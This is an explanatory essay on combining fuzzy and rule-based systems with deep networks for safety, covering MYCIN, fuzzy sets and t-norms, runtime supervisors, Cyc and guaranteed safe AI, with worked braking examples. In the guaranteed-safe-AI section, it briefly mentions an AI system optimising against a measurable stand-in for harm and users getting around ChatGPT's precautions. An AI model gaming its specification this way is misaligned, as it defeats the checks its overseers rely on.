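# Fuzzy and knowledge-based systems as safety supplements to deep learning: how the combinations work and what the evidence shows

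## Neural networks, written rules and fuzzy logic

A deep neural network learns a task from examples and stores what it learns as a large collection of numbers. A knowledge-based system stores its knowledge as explicit facts and rules, separate from the procedure that reasons over them. A fuzzy system is a knowledge-based system whose rules use graded terms such as "short" or "hot". Networks are now the usual choice for recognising images, speech and text, and engineers also use them in vehicles and hospitals, where a mistake can injure someone. People can read and check written rules, which they cannot easily do with a network, so many researchers propose adding rules to networks as a safety supplement.

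### How a deep network computes

A neural network might receive the distance to the car ahead and the speed at which that distance is shrinking, and compute how hard to brake. It consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero.

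Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap is 0.3 and the closing speed is 0.6. A unit with weights −2 and 1.5 and a constant of 0.2 computes −0.6 + 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.5 and outputs 0.5. If the gap widens to 0.8, the sum falls to −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces the brake pressure. "Deep" refers to the number of layers.

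A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It runs the network on an example, measures the error with a formula called the loss, calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes those changes. It repeats this over a very large number of examples.

In the toy unit above, one could guess that the weight of −2 means "a long gap makes braking less necessary", but such guesses mostly fail in a network with millions of weights or more. If a later layer multiplies this unit's output by a negative number, the unit's effect on the brake reverses. Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. If both weights and the constant are doubled, and the weight that the next layer applies to the output is halved, the network computes exactly the same function. An engineer therefore cannot look up a rule such as "never let the gap fall below 10 metres" in the network,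 or type one in. Researchers do recover parts of what a network computes by experimenting on its units, but the work is slow.

How much interpretability matters depends on the task. In *The Need for Fuzzy AI*, the computer scientist Jonathan Garibaldi grants that deep learning can lack interpretability, but points out that people also recognise faces and speak their native language without consulting explicit rules. Explicit rules are more useful for traffic lights, because telling a learner to stop at red is far quicker than letting the learner work this out by trial and error. Garibaldi uses tasks of this sort to argue for knowledge-based methods as a complement to neural networks.

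### Written rules and the trail they leave

The classic knowledge-based system is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections. It was an expert system, meaning that its rules came from human specialists. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe its parts: a database of facts, a set of IF-THEN rules, and a rule interpreter, the procedure that picks and applies rules. The interpreter works backwards from a goal, such as the identity of an organism. It finds the rules that could settle the goal and turns each unknown condition in those rules into a new goal. If no rule can supply a condition, the program prompts the physician for it.

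In one consultation the reasoning ran through three rules, here in order from the evidence up to the conclusion:

1. Rule 027 supplied strong evidence (0.8) that the organism is facultative, which means that it can grow with or without oxygen.
2. Rule 037: IF the organism is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and facultative, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.
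3. Rule 003: IF the blood culture came from a sterile source, and the organism agrees with a member of that family in its response to air, THEN there is strong evidence (0.9) that this member is the organism's identity.

When the program asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see Rule 037, with the conditions already established and the one still to be settled. Typing WHY again brought up Rule 003. Asking HOW the program had concluded "facultative" brought up Rule 027, and asking HOW it knew the gram stain brought up the physician's own answer to question 11. Each step can therefore be traced to a numbered rule or a recorded answer, so someone who doubts the diagnosis can find the faulty one. The program produces these explanations from its log of the rules it tried, including those that failed and why, so they describe the reasoning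 it actually used.

(The figures 0.8 and 0.9 are certainty factors: how strongly one should believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. They are not degrees of membership in a fuzzy set, which come up below.)

The trace shows which rule fired, but not whether the rule deserves trust. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the project's own retrospective and the closing chapter of the book on MYCIN, explains that the designers meant each rule to be a separate piece of knowledge that people could understand or change without touching the others. But the rule format doesn't mark what kind of knowledge a rule holds. A chance association (more left-handed patients among one hospital's *E. coli* cases) looks the same as a causal one (streptomycin can cause deafness).

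MYCIN also chose its answers from a fixed list of 120 organisms. The chapter recommends the method for "closed world" problems, where a bounded vocabulary covers everything that can come up. A road may not meet this condition. Studies had shown that MYCIN made excellent decisions, but its team never ran the planned hospital-ward trial and retired the knowledge base in 1978.

### Degrees instead of thresholds

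MYCIN's conditions are crisp, meaning that each is either true or false, such as whether an organism is rod-shaped. Measured quantities fit this format badly because whoever writes the rule has to pick a cut-off. If "short gap" means less than 30 metres, a gap of 29.9 metres triggers the rule and one of 30.1 metres does not, though no driver could tell the two apart.

Garibaldi describes Expert DataCare, an expert system that interpreted blood samples from the umbilical cord to judge whether a newborn had suffered from lack of oxygen. The crisp version performed well enough for clinical use, but its developers saw weaknesses in cases close to a boundary, so they rewrote the rules in fuzzy form. They then had to work out how to show that the fuzzy version was better.

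The idea they drew on comes from *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965). An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not. A fuzzy set A has a membership function f_A, which gives each thing x a membership degree f_A(x) between 0 and 1. If the function takes only the values 0 and 1, A is an ordinary set. Zadeh's example is the set of numbers "much greater than 1", where he suggests a degree of 0 for the number 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He calls such a characterisation precise "albeit subjective", since the function is exact but a person chose it.

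For the braking example, let every gap up to 10 metres be short to degree 1, every gap from 50 metres upwards be short to degree 0, and let the degree fall in a straight line between them:

short(g) = (50 − g) / 40, for g between 10 and 50 metres.

A gap of 20 metres is then short to degree 0.75, and a gap of 30 metres to degree 0.5, so the classification no longer changes abruptly at 30 metres. Two softer limits, at 10 and 50 metres, replace the single arbitrary cut-off, but someone still has to choose and justify both.

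Zadeh also extends the usual set operations to fuzzy sets. The degree of NOT A is 1 minus the degree of A, the degree of A OR B is the larger of the two degrees, and the degree of A AND B is the smaller.

### Three formulas for AND

Taking the smaller degree is only one way to compute AND. A formula for AND is called a t-norm (triangular norm). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* defines a t-norm as an operation on degrees in which neither order nor grouping matters, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining any degree with 1 leaves that degree unchanged. Three t-norms dominate in practice, and every other continuous t-norm is pieced together from these three.

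| t-norm | a AND b | 0.75 AND 0.6 | 0.5 AND 0.5 | ten conditions at 0.9 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(a, b) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product | ab | 0.45 | 0.25 | about 0.35 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |

All three formulas agree with ordinary logic when the inputs are 0 or 1, but they can differ a lot in between. Suppose the rule is "IF the gap is short AND the closing speed is high, THEN brake hard", and the two conditions are true to degrees 0.75 and 0.6. The combined condition then holds to degree 0.6 under the minimum, 0.45 under the product and 0.35 under the Łukasiewicz formula. A system that acts only above 0.5 would brake only under the minimum. A fuzzy controller usually blends the outputs of several rules in proportion to such degrees instead of applying a cut-off. With ten conditions, each true to degree 0.9, the minimum still gives 0.9, while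 the Łukasiewicz formula gives 0.

The formulas also treat contradictions differently. A gap of 30 metres is short to degree 0.5 and not short to degree 0.5. Under the minimum, "short and not short" holds to degree 0.5, while under the Łukasiewicz formula it always holds to degree 0. A safety reviewer should ask about the choice of formula, although these differences don't show that any one formula is correct.

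### "Fairly short" is not "probably short"

Membership degrees are not probabilities, although they look like them. Zadeh describes a fuzzy set as "completely nonstatistical in nature". If a perfect sensor reads 20 metres, the gap is *fairly* short, to degree 0.75, even though the distance is known exactly. By contrast, the gap is *probably* short if the sensor is dirty and there is a 75% chance that the car ahead is very close. A better reading would then show whether it is.

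The course page *Relationship of fuzzy classifiers to statistical classifiers and neural classifiers* retells an illustration by the fuzzy-systems researcher James Bezdek. A person dying of thirst finds two labelled bottles. The contents of the first have a membership degree of 0.9 in the class of non-poisonous drinking water, so it may hold swamp water, which is unpleasant but close to drinkable. The second has a 90% probability of holding pure water and a 10% probability of holding poison, so drinking from it could be fatal.

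Not all statisticians accepted this as a case for fuzzy sets. Woodall and Davis (1994), in *Comments on "Editorial"*, argue that probability can come much closer to doing what Bezdek's membership degree does, which weakens the argument for using membership at all. For instance, 0.75 could be read as the share of drivers who would call a 20-metre gap short. This is a fair objection to the claim that fuzzy sets are indispensable, but the two sentences about the gap still differ.

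Fuzzy degrees also combine differently from probabilities. In fuzzy logic, the degrees of A and B determine the degree of "A and B". Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) observe in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* that the probability of sun at noon and rain at midnight depends on how the two events are related, as well as on the probability of each. If each has probability 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The Łukasiewicz t-norm gives 0, the minimum gives 0.5, and the product gives 0.25, which is correct if the events are independent. A designer who treats a network's confidence scores as membership degrees and combines them with a t-norm therefore makes an assumption about dependence, perhaps without noticing. Also, 75% confidence that a sign is a stop sign does not mean that the sign is a stop sign to degree 0.75.

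### What counts as safe

A system is safe to the extent that it avoids harmful outputs and actions, keeps to limits that people have stated, and lets people find and correct its faults. Safety differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. Suppose two braking systems each make 10,000 decisions. The first makes 10 errors, all failures to brake for a pedestrian. The second makes 100 errors, all light braking on an empty road. The first is more accurate, at 99.9% against 99%, but the second is safer for pedestrians.

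An average also cannot show whether a system ever breaks a stated limit. A system that always keeps to a limit can still do harm if the limit is wrong, such as a minimum gap of 10 metres at motorway speed, which is too short.

Garibaldi proposes a different standard for expert systems. The system and a panel of experts are given the same hard cases, and the system may be deployed if their answers show no statistical difference, whatever the absolute level of performance. Because this measures agreement with experts, a system that shares the panel's mistakes would pass. A small test may also miss a real difference. The result is therefore at best part of the evidence for safety in the sense above.

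### What advocates claim for each method

The claims below recur in the literature or follow from how each method works. They need to be tested against evidence, which may not support some of them.

| | Deep network | Crisp rules | Fuzzy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from raw data | Strong on speech, handwriting and faces (Garibaldi) | Weak: people must write the rules | Weak on raw images or sound; data can tune the membership functions |
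| Stated limits | No place to enter a limit directly | Exact, if the rule is right | Exact only if the blending of rules preserves the limit |
| Readability | Poor | People can follow each rule by itself | Good: rules use everyday words, though the blended result is harder to follow |
| Upkeep | Needs new data and retraining | Easy for one rule; building and maintaining a large set is the hard part (*Major Lessons from This Work*) | As for crisp rules, plus the membership functions |
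| Unforeseen cases | Always gives an answer, which may be wrong without warning | No answer, or a wrong one, outside the closed world | Smoother near boundaries, no help where no rule applies |

The course page that retells the bottle story adds that fuzzy systems cope badly with many features or rules, while networks cope well. Counting the rules supports the claim about fuzzy systems. With three fuzzy sets per input and one rule for every combination, two inputs need 9 rules and ten inputs need 59,049, which is too many for anyone to read. The same page states that an expert can set up a fuzzy classifier close to the right answer from the beginning. Developers now routinely start networks from weights already trained on another task, so the page's claim that a network can start only from random weights no longer holds.

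### Where rules can attach to a network

Any system that joins a neural network to explicit rules, logic or a knowledge base is a neuro-symbolic system. In the braking example, an engineer could attach the rule about short gaps at four places:

- **Inside the network.** The designer makes particular units stand for "gap is short" or for a whole rule, and training adjusts where "short" begins. This is a neuro-fuzzy network.
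- **In its training.** The designer adds a constraint penalty, a term in the loss that grows as the outputs break the rule. Training then pushes the weights towards obedience, but nothing excludes a violation on a new input.
- **On its output.** A constraint layer, which is a final computation after the network's own, raises the brake pressure to the required minimum whenever the network's figure falls short of it.
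- **Around its actions.** A runtime supervisor, separate from the network, checks each proposed action against the rules and replaces an unsafe one. It needs no access to the weights, so it can also guard a network that somebody else built.

Wherever the rule sits, it needs a value for the gap, and in a modern car that value may come from a network that interprets camera images. If the network estimates the gap at 60 metres when the car ahead is 20 metres away, "short" has degree 0 and the rule has no effect. A proof that the brakes will always engage in time therefore holds only if the rules, the model of the world and the inputs are correct.

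## Arguments for and against adding rules to deep learning

Rules take work to write and attach, so their advocates need to show that a network alone is missing something. They make two separate arguments. The first, from capability, is that networks cannot do certain tasks well, such as reasoning in several steps, without help from rules. The second, from assurance, is that nobody can show in advance that a network will keep to a stated limit, however well it performs, whereas a rule outside the network can enforce one. Results from 2026 have considerably weakened the capability argument but have little effect on the assurance argument.

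### Knowledge that is cheaper to state than to learn

Garibaldi argues for fuzzy supplements to deep learning from three premises:

1. Some knowledge is cheaper to state than to learn from examples.
2. Nearly all the knowledge that experts rely on is uncertain, and so is every measurement they apply it to.
3. Fuzzy rules can express uncertain knowledge in a form that people can read.

He concludes that fuzzy knowledge-based systems should work alongside networks in some settings. Besides the red light itself, he mentions the rules on turning at a red light, which differ between countries. A visitor should read these rules rather than learn them from experience in each place. The argument for rules is stronger in robotics. Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Which AI for robotics?*, note that collecting enough attempts to train a network can destroy too many robots, and that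 failed attempts by flying robots put people at risk.

The red-light example supports written rules but not fuzzy ones, because a light is either red or not and a crisp rule is enough. Garibaldi's umbilical-cord system is a better argument for fuzzy rules, because its crisp rules handled borderline blood samples poorly. Even there, probabilities could be used to handle the measurement error instead.

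A more serious objection is that a developer can now state the knowledge easily without a rule base, by pasting the page about turning on red into a language model's instructions. But the pasted text only influences what the model does, while a constraint layer or a runtime supervisor applies the rule whatever the network computes. Garibaldi's argument therefore still applies where a limit has to hold every time, but it is much weaker where good average behaviour is enough.

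Garibaldi considers another objection, that developers could keep the network and add a separate component to explain its decisions afterwards. He accepts that this is possible but replies that it would be perverse to ignore knowledge that people already have in explicit form. An explanation that comes after an action also cannot prevent that action, which matters for safety.

### Is matching the experts a safe standard?

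Garibaldi's standard for deployment is that a system should do as well as experts on hard cases. The standard comes from Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person. The system may make about as many mistakes as the experts do, so it must make none where they always answer correctly.

He describes two medical tests of this kind. In the first, 17 experts reviewed 50 births using recordings made during labour, and agreed with one another about 60–75% of the time. An expert system agreed with them about 68% of the time, which is within the experts' own range. In the second, six experts ranked 50 newborns by how severely they had lacked oxygen. The rank correlation between the experts and Expert DataCare, the umbilical-cord system, was 0.95, where 1 means an identical order.

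A correlation like this can hide a dangerous error. If a system ranked the 50 newborns exactly as an expert did, except that it put the sickest one in 25th place, the correlation would still be 0.97. Detecting the error requires checking how the system ranked that infant. Expert DataCare did not make this mistake. It and all six experts ranked the same infant first, and that infant later died.

Under this standard, consistency can oddly count against a system, because an observer could use it to pick out the machine. Two of the experts changed their minds about many cases when they repeated the ranking a month later, while Expert DataCare gives the same answer every time. Garibaldi does not require a system to vary, but he thinks variation may help. His team added it by shifting the membership functions slightly at random, and shifts of 3% of the measurement scale came closest to the experts'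 own variation.

The team then tried the idea on 1,306 breast-cancer cases, using a fuzzy version of a hospital's rules for recommending chemotherapy. The fixed version matched the clinicians' decisions in 84.8% of cases. A majority vote over 30 runs with 8% shifts matched them in 87.4%, or 33 more cases. The comparison does not show whether more patients recovered, and Garibaldi presents it as an illustration rather than proof of a benefit.

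His best defence of the standard is that people will die while we wait for perfection. Road accidents killed an estimated 1.25 million people in 2010. If driverless cars cut that number a hundredfold, it would be foolish to reject them because they still killed more than 10,000 people a year. This is persuasive, but it relies on counting deaths. A car with one-hundredth of the human death rate would be easy to distinguish from a human driver, and nobody would object. A safer standard would compare how often the system and the experts cause serious harm, and separately check whether the system ever breaks a stated limit.

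### Fuzzy terms as a translation between numbers and words

*Why Fuzzy Techniques in Explainable AI?*, by Cohen, Bokati and colleagues, argues that fuzzy techniques are the natural tool for explaining AI. No tool is right every time, so people need reasons to tell good advice from bad, but a trained network gives its recommendations without any. Explaining them means translating the network's numbers into the words people use to give reasons, and fuzzy techniques have connected numbers and words since the 1960s.

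A fuzzy layer can translate a network's output into an accurate statement without explaining why the network produced that output. Suppose a network outputs a brake pressure of 0.8, and a fuzzy layer turns this into "brake hard, because the gap is short". The gap may be short, but the network may have reacted to a shadow on the road. The statement gives the actual reasoning only if the fuzzy rules themselves computed the pressure.

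Garibaldi calls fuzzy systems "grey box systems". Clinicians who read his chemotherapy rules often say they understand the program, although only a few specialists know exactly how the rules combine into a recommendation. He argues that even this partial understanding is more than a deep network offers. Experiments are needed to show whether it helps people make better decisions.

Cohen and colleagues also ask which formula for AND a designer should use. An expert who gives a degree of confidence twice will give slightly different numbers, and the formula passes some of this variation on to the result. The best choice depends on what the designer wants to avoid:

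- **A single drone.** One large deviation can cause a crash, so the designer should minimise the worst case. If each input can move by up to δ, the minimum also moves by at most δ. The product can move by 2δ − δ², which happens when both inputs fall from 1 to 1 − δ.
- **A swarm of drones.** The designer can afford to lose a few, so the typical deviation matters more. For a formula f(a, b), the team measures this by the integral of (∂f/∂a)² + (∂f/∂b)² over all a and b between 0 and 1. For the product the derivatives are b and a, which gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. For the minimum, one derivative is 1 and the other is 0 almost everywhere, which gives 1.

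| t-norm | Largest change if each input moves by up to 0.1 | Average sensitivity (the integral) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 1 |
| Product | 0.19 | 2/3 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.20 | 1 |

The minimum is therefore better for the single drone and the product is better for the swarm, which gives a safety reviewer a concrete reason to prefer one formula over another. But both criteria measure how steadily a controller behaves, not whether an explanation is true or whether anyone understands it.

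### Cyc and the cost of writing knowledge down

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, want far more than a few traffic rules. Doug Lenat led Cyc, a project that has spent four decades writing everyday knowledge in formal logic. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of deep learning. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Where mistakes are costly, a system should be able to justify each answer, down to the source of every fact it used.
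2. Language models learn to produce plausible text and cannot reliably do this. When a physician asked ChatGPT for a reference, it supplied a convincing journal article that did not exist.
3. A program that reasons over explicit rules can do it, because it keeps a record of every step.

They conclude that a trustworthy general AI will have to combine the two. In one of their examples, the reasoner has to determine whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. It assumes that the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction from a chain of rules: a daughter is one's child, people love their children, a first step is an accomplishment, an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. The chain also explains why the reasoner concludes that the person is smiling.

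Each step is logically valid, but the rules are true only by default. Some people, for example, do not love their children. Lenat and Marcus therefore call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. If a chain uses six rules and each holds independently in 95% of cases, all six hold in only about 74%. As with MYCIN's traces, the conclusion can be wrong even when every step is recorded.

The larger objection is the amount of work needed to write the rules. Cyc's staff read ordinary sentences and wrote down what the writer took for granted. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows the wet head belongs to the horse, because horses have heads and barns do not. They then had to generalise each fact, translate it into logic, and specify the contexts where it applies. The tens of millions of entries took about 2,000 person-years, even with software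 to help, and adding more people generally lowered the total output.

Good generalisations save a lot of work. Cyc would have needed about a hundred million separate rules, such as "a moose is not a mouse", to distinguish 10,000 kinds of living thing pair by pair. Its staff instead loaded the biological classification and added one rule, that two groups do not overlap unless one contains the other.

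Reasoning over so much knowledge was also slow. Cyc's general theorem prover could in principle work on any statement in the system, but more than a million queries in a row ran out of time when they reached it. The team switched the prover off about ten years before the paper appeared and now relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners. If Cyc is used as a safety check and finds no objection to an answer, it may have run out of time before finding one.

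Outsiders have also had trouble using Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts Lenat and Marcus's diagnosis of language models, but describes Cyc as a complex, proprietary system that had a lukewarm reception outside the company. If only the company can examine the rules, the public benefits little from their being auditable.

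MYCIN, the 1970s program for bacterial infections, had a much narrower subject and good rules, but hospitals never used it routinely. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu et al., 1979), eight specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing whether MYCIN or a physician had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty physicians. MYCIN would probably have met Garibaldi's standard. The work that rules require may not be the whole reason hospitals didn't use it, since physicians also had to answer a long series of questions at a terminal. But any hospital that adopted MYCIN would have needed someone to revise the rules for each new drug and each resistant strain.

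Lenat and Marcus reply that language models could draft the rules. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the formula looked nearly right, but it had the date touching the object. The team thought Cyc might repair such drafts with less effort than translating the English itself. Newer models presumably make fewer such errors. That would reduce the work of writing rules more than the work of checking them, because a person still has to confirm that each rule means what its author intended.

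### Whether bigger networks make rules unnecessary

In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly make the mistake of building human knowledge into their programs. This helps for a while, but as computation becomes cheaper, general methods that can use more of it, chiefly search and learning, overtake the hand-built programs. Sutton draws his examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If he is right, effort spent on adding rules to deep learning is mostly wasted.

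The essay's prediction about performance has held up well, but it is less relevant to limits on what a system may do. AlphaGo learned which moves were good, but its programmers gave it the rules of Go instead of having it learn from experience that, for example, it may not play on an occupied point. It searched only among legal moves.

In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that scaling is not enough. They list six weaknesses of purely neural systems: they are poor at structured reasoning, need a lot of data, have difficulty incorporating expert knowledge, are opaque, lack guarantees, and fail when conditions differ from the training data. They cite several studies in which language models failed at planning and at following procedures exactly, and conclude that a separate logical solver is unavoidable.

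This is now difficult to maintain as a general claim that systems built on language models cannot reason through hard, unfamiliar problems. The paper appeared in March 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI, the organisation behind the FrontierMath benchmark, declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated, meaning that the best models now solve so much of it that it no longer shows which is better.

Belle and Marcus have a possible answer, because they count a language model that runs code in an interpreter as neuro-symbolic. A success that relies on such tools could therefore support their view. They also cite Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, in which a language model works with a symbolic deduction engine. The answer has some merit, but it defines "neuro-symbolic" so broadly that few results could count against their thesis. It also doesn't help much with safety, because a safety rule has to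 stop the model from doing something, whereas an interpreter carries out whatever calculation the model requests.

The capability argument may be stronger for physical tasks. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports an experiment by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz that compared a neuro-symbolic system with models that turn images and instructions directly into robot actions. On a task with three blocks, the neuro-symbolic system succeeded 95% of the time and the best purely neural model 34%. With four blocks, which the system had not seen before, it succeeded 78% of the time, while both neural models failed. It also used far less energy. The difference is large, but it comes from one family of tasks, and symbolic planners are well suited to tasks with a few clear rules. Better neural models could close the gap, as they did in mathematics.

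A higher test score still doesn't guarantee that a deep learning system will stay within a safety limit. The limit has to hold for every input, including those an attacker picks on purpose, and a test covers only a sample. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

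A long test record without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a car drives a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This overstates the evidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure. The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them.

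### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues take the argument from assurance furthest. They reason that developers of safety-critical AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, that tests alone cannot provide enough confidence, and that a mathematical guarantee could. Their precedent is bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, needs three components:

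- **A safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A verifier:** a procedure that produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Suppose the specification for a braking system requires that the gap to the car ahead never fall below 10 metres, and both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. In the world model, the car ahead can slow by at most 8 metres per second squared, and the car behind responds within half a second and then slows by at least 6 metres per second squared.

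The verifier checks the worst case, in which the car ahead stops after 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. The car behind covers 10 metres before it responds and 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 metres while braking, so it needs 43.3 metres. The gap shrinks by 18.3 metres, so a starting gap of 29 metres is enough. The proof doesn't depend on predicting what the other driver will do, because it covers everything the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, which is too complex to predict accurately with a readable model. How the network works inside doesn't matter either, as long as a supervisor starts the braking on time.

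Now suppose the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. The car behind still needs 43.3 metres to stop and has only 29, so it crashes. This can happen even though the proof is valid, because the world model doesn't include collisions.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes this objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. In his view, the three components only move the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that engineers have known the practical limits of such proofs for decades, and he doubts that the proofs will give strong guarantees against major AI threats soon. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, calls these the two most substantive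 critiques on record.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this helps in the lorry example because a reviewer who reads "at most 8" can ask about collisions. Reviewers may still overlook other assumptions.

They also suggest including the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that guaranteed probability is only 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million. Useful guarantees over long periods need extremely accurate models, which engineers are more likely to have for brakes than for an economy. Billard and colleagues also prefer to combine learning with prior knowledge and control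 methods that have provable guarantees, but for physical robots, whose dynamics engineers can model to a useful degree.

The specification is the other weak point, because many of the most important harms are hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation. A specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A measurable stand-in, such as a list of forbidden topics, may track harm well until a system starts to optimise against it. If the specification is learned from human judgements, several candidates fit the data equally well, and the result is usually another network that people cannot read. Belle and Marcus, who favour rules, concede that formal methods may miss harms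 that nobody can quantify.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do. AI systems could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict. Meanwhile, they recommend starting with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a DNA synthesiser cannot produce certain pathogens. A minimum gap between cars is also easy to state.

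"Harm" also has borderline cases. A fuzzy set could represent them as degrees of harm, which would avoid an abrupt line between harmful and harmless advice. But someone would still have to choose the membership function and the degree at which the chatbot must refuse, and people who disagree about what counts as harm would disagree about both.

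## How a fuzzy controller works, and what clinical trials show

A fuzzy controller computes a number, such as how hard to brake, by blending IF-THEN rules over fuzzy sets. Engineers were building such controllers long before deep learning. Because they need no neural network, they show what fuzzy rules can contribute by themselves.

### From two measurements to one braking command

Suppose a car is 18 metres behind another and closing at 6 metres per second. Its controller has four rules:

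- IF the gap is short AND the closing speed is fast, THEN brake at 8 m/s².
- IF the gap is short AND the closing speed is slow, THEN brake at 3 m/s².
- IF the gap is long AND the closing speed is fast, THEN brake at 3 m/s².
- IF the gap is long AND the closing speed is slow, THEN do not brake.

The controller first turns each measurement into membership degrees, a step called fuzzification. The degree of "short" is 1 up to 10 metres and falls in a straight line to 0 at 30 metres, a narrower range than in the earlier example. A gap of 18 metres is therefore short to degree 0.6 and long to degree 0.4. The degree of "fast" rises in a straight line from 0 at zero closing speed to 1 at 10 m/s, so a closing speed of 6 m/s is fast to degree 0.6 and slow to degree 0.4.

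Next, each rule fires to the degree that its whole condition holds, which depends on the t-norm. The controller then multiplies each rule's braking figure by its firing degree, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the degrees:

braking = (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + w₄u₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄),

where w is a rule's firing degree and u its braking figure.

| Rule | Braking (m/s²) | Degree, product | Degree × braking | Degree, minimum | Degree × braking |
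|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, fast | 8 | 0.36 | 2.88 | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| short, slow | 3 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| long, fast | 3 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| long, slow | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Sum | | 1.00 | 4.32 | 1.8 | 7.2 |

The product gives 4.32 m/s², and the minimum gives 7.2 / 1.8 = 4.0 m/s². The Łukasiewicz formula would be a bad choice here. It gives the short-fast rule a degree of 0.2 and every other rule 0, so the car brakes at the full 8 m/s². If the gap then grows to 20 metres and the closing speed drops to 5 m/s, all four rules get a degree of 0 and the controller divides zero by zero.

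An investigator can trace the 4.32 back to its rules. Two-thirds (2.88) comes from the short-fast rule, and the rest equally from short-slow and long-fast. An engineer can also predict what an edit will do. Under the product, raising the short-fast figure from 8 to 9 adds 0.36 in this situation and nothing when the gap is 30 metres or more, because the rule doesn't fire there. Engineers can't predict in the same way which situations will be affected by changing one weight in a deep network.

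Because the controller blends its rules, it reaches 8 m/s² only when the degrees for "short" and "fast" are both 1, which means a gap of 10 metres or less and a closing speed of at least 10 m/s. Someone who has read only the rules might expect that figure whenever the gap is short and the closing speed fast.

### Rules with fuzzy outputs

The rules above end in numbers, which makes them Takagi-Sugeno rules, named after the engineers Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno. In general, these rules end in a formula over the inputs, such as "brake at 0.5 times the closing speed", and a fixed number is the simplest case. Mamdani rules end in a fuzzy set instead, such as "brake hard". Ebrahim Mamdani and Sedrak Assilian had used them earlier to control a small steam engine.

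To turn the four rules into Mamdani rules, let "hard" be a triangle over the braking scale that rises from 7 to a peak at 8 and falls back to 0 at 9 m/s². Let "light" be the same triangle around 3. "None" has degree 1 at 0 m/s² and falls to 0 at 1. (Designers usually let neighbouring sets overlap, but separate sets make the arithmetic shorter.)

With the minimum as the t-norm, the controller cuts off each output set at its rule's firing degree. "Hard" keeps only the part below 0.6, and "light" and "none" keep the parts below 0.4. The controller overlays the three clipped shapes and takes their centre of gravity along the braking scale. This last step, which turns a fuzzy result back into one number, is called defuzzification. The clipped areas are 0.84, 0.64 and 0.32, with centres at 8, 3 and about 0.41, so the result is

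(0.84 × 8 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.32 × 0.41) / 1.80 ≈ 4.9 m/s².

The same four rules produced 4.0, 4.32, 4.9 and 8 m/s², depending on how the designer combined them. A safety reviewer therefore has to check the defuzzification method as well as the t-norm.

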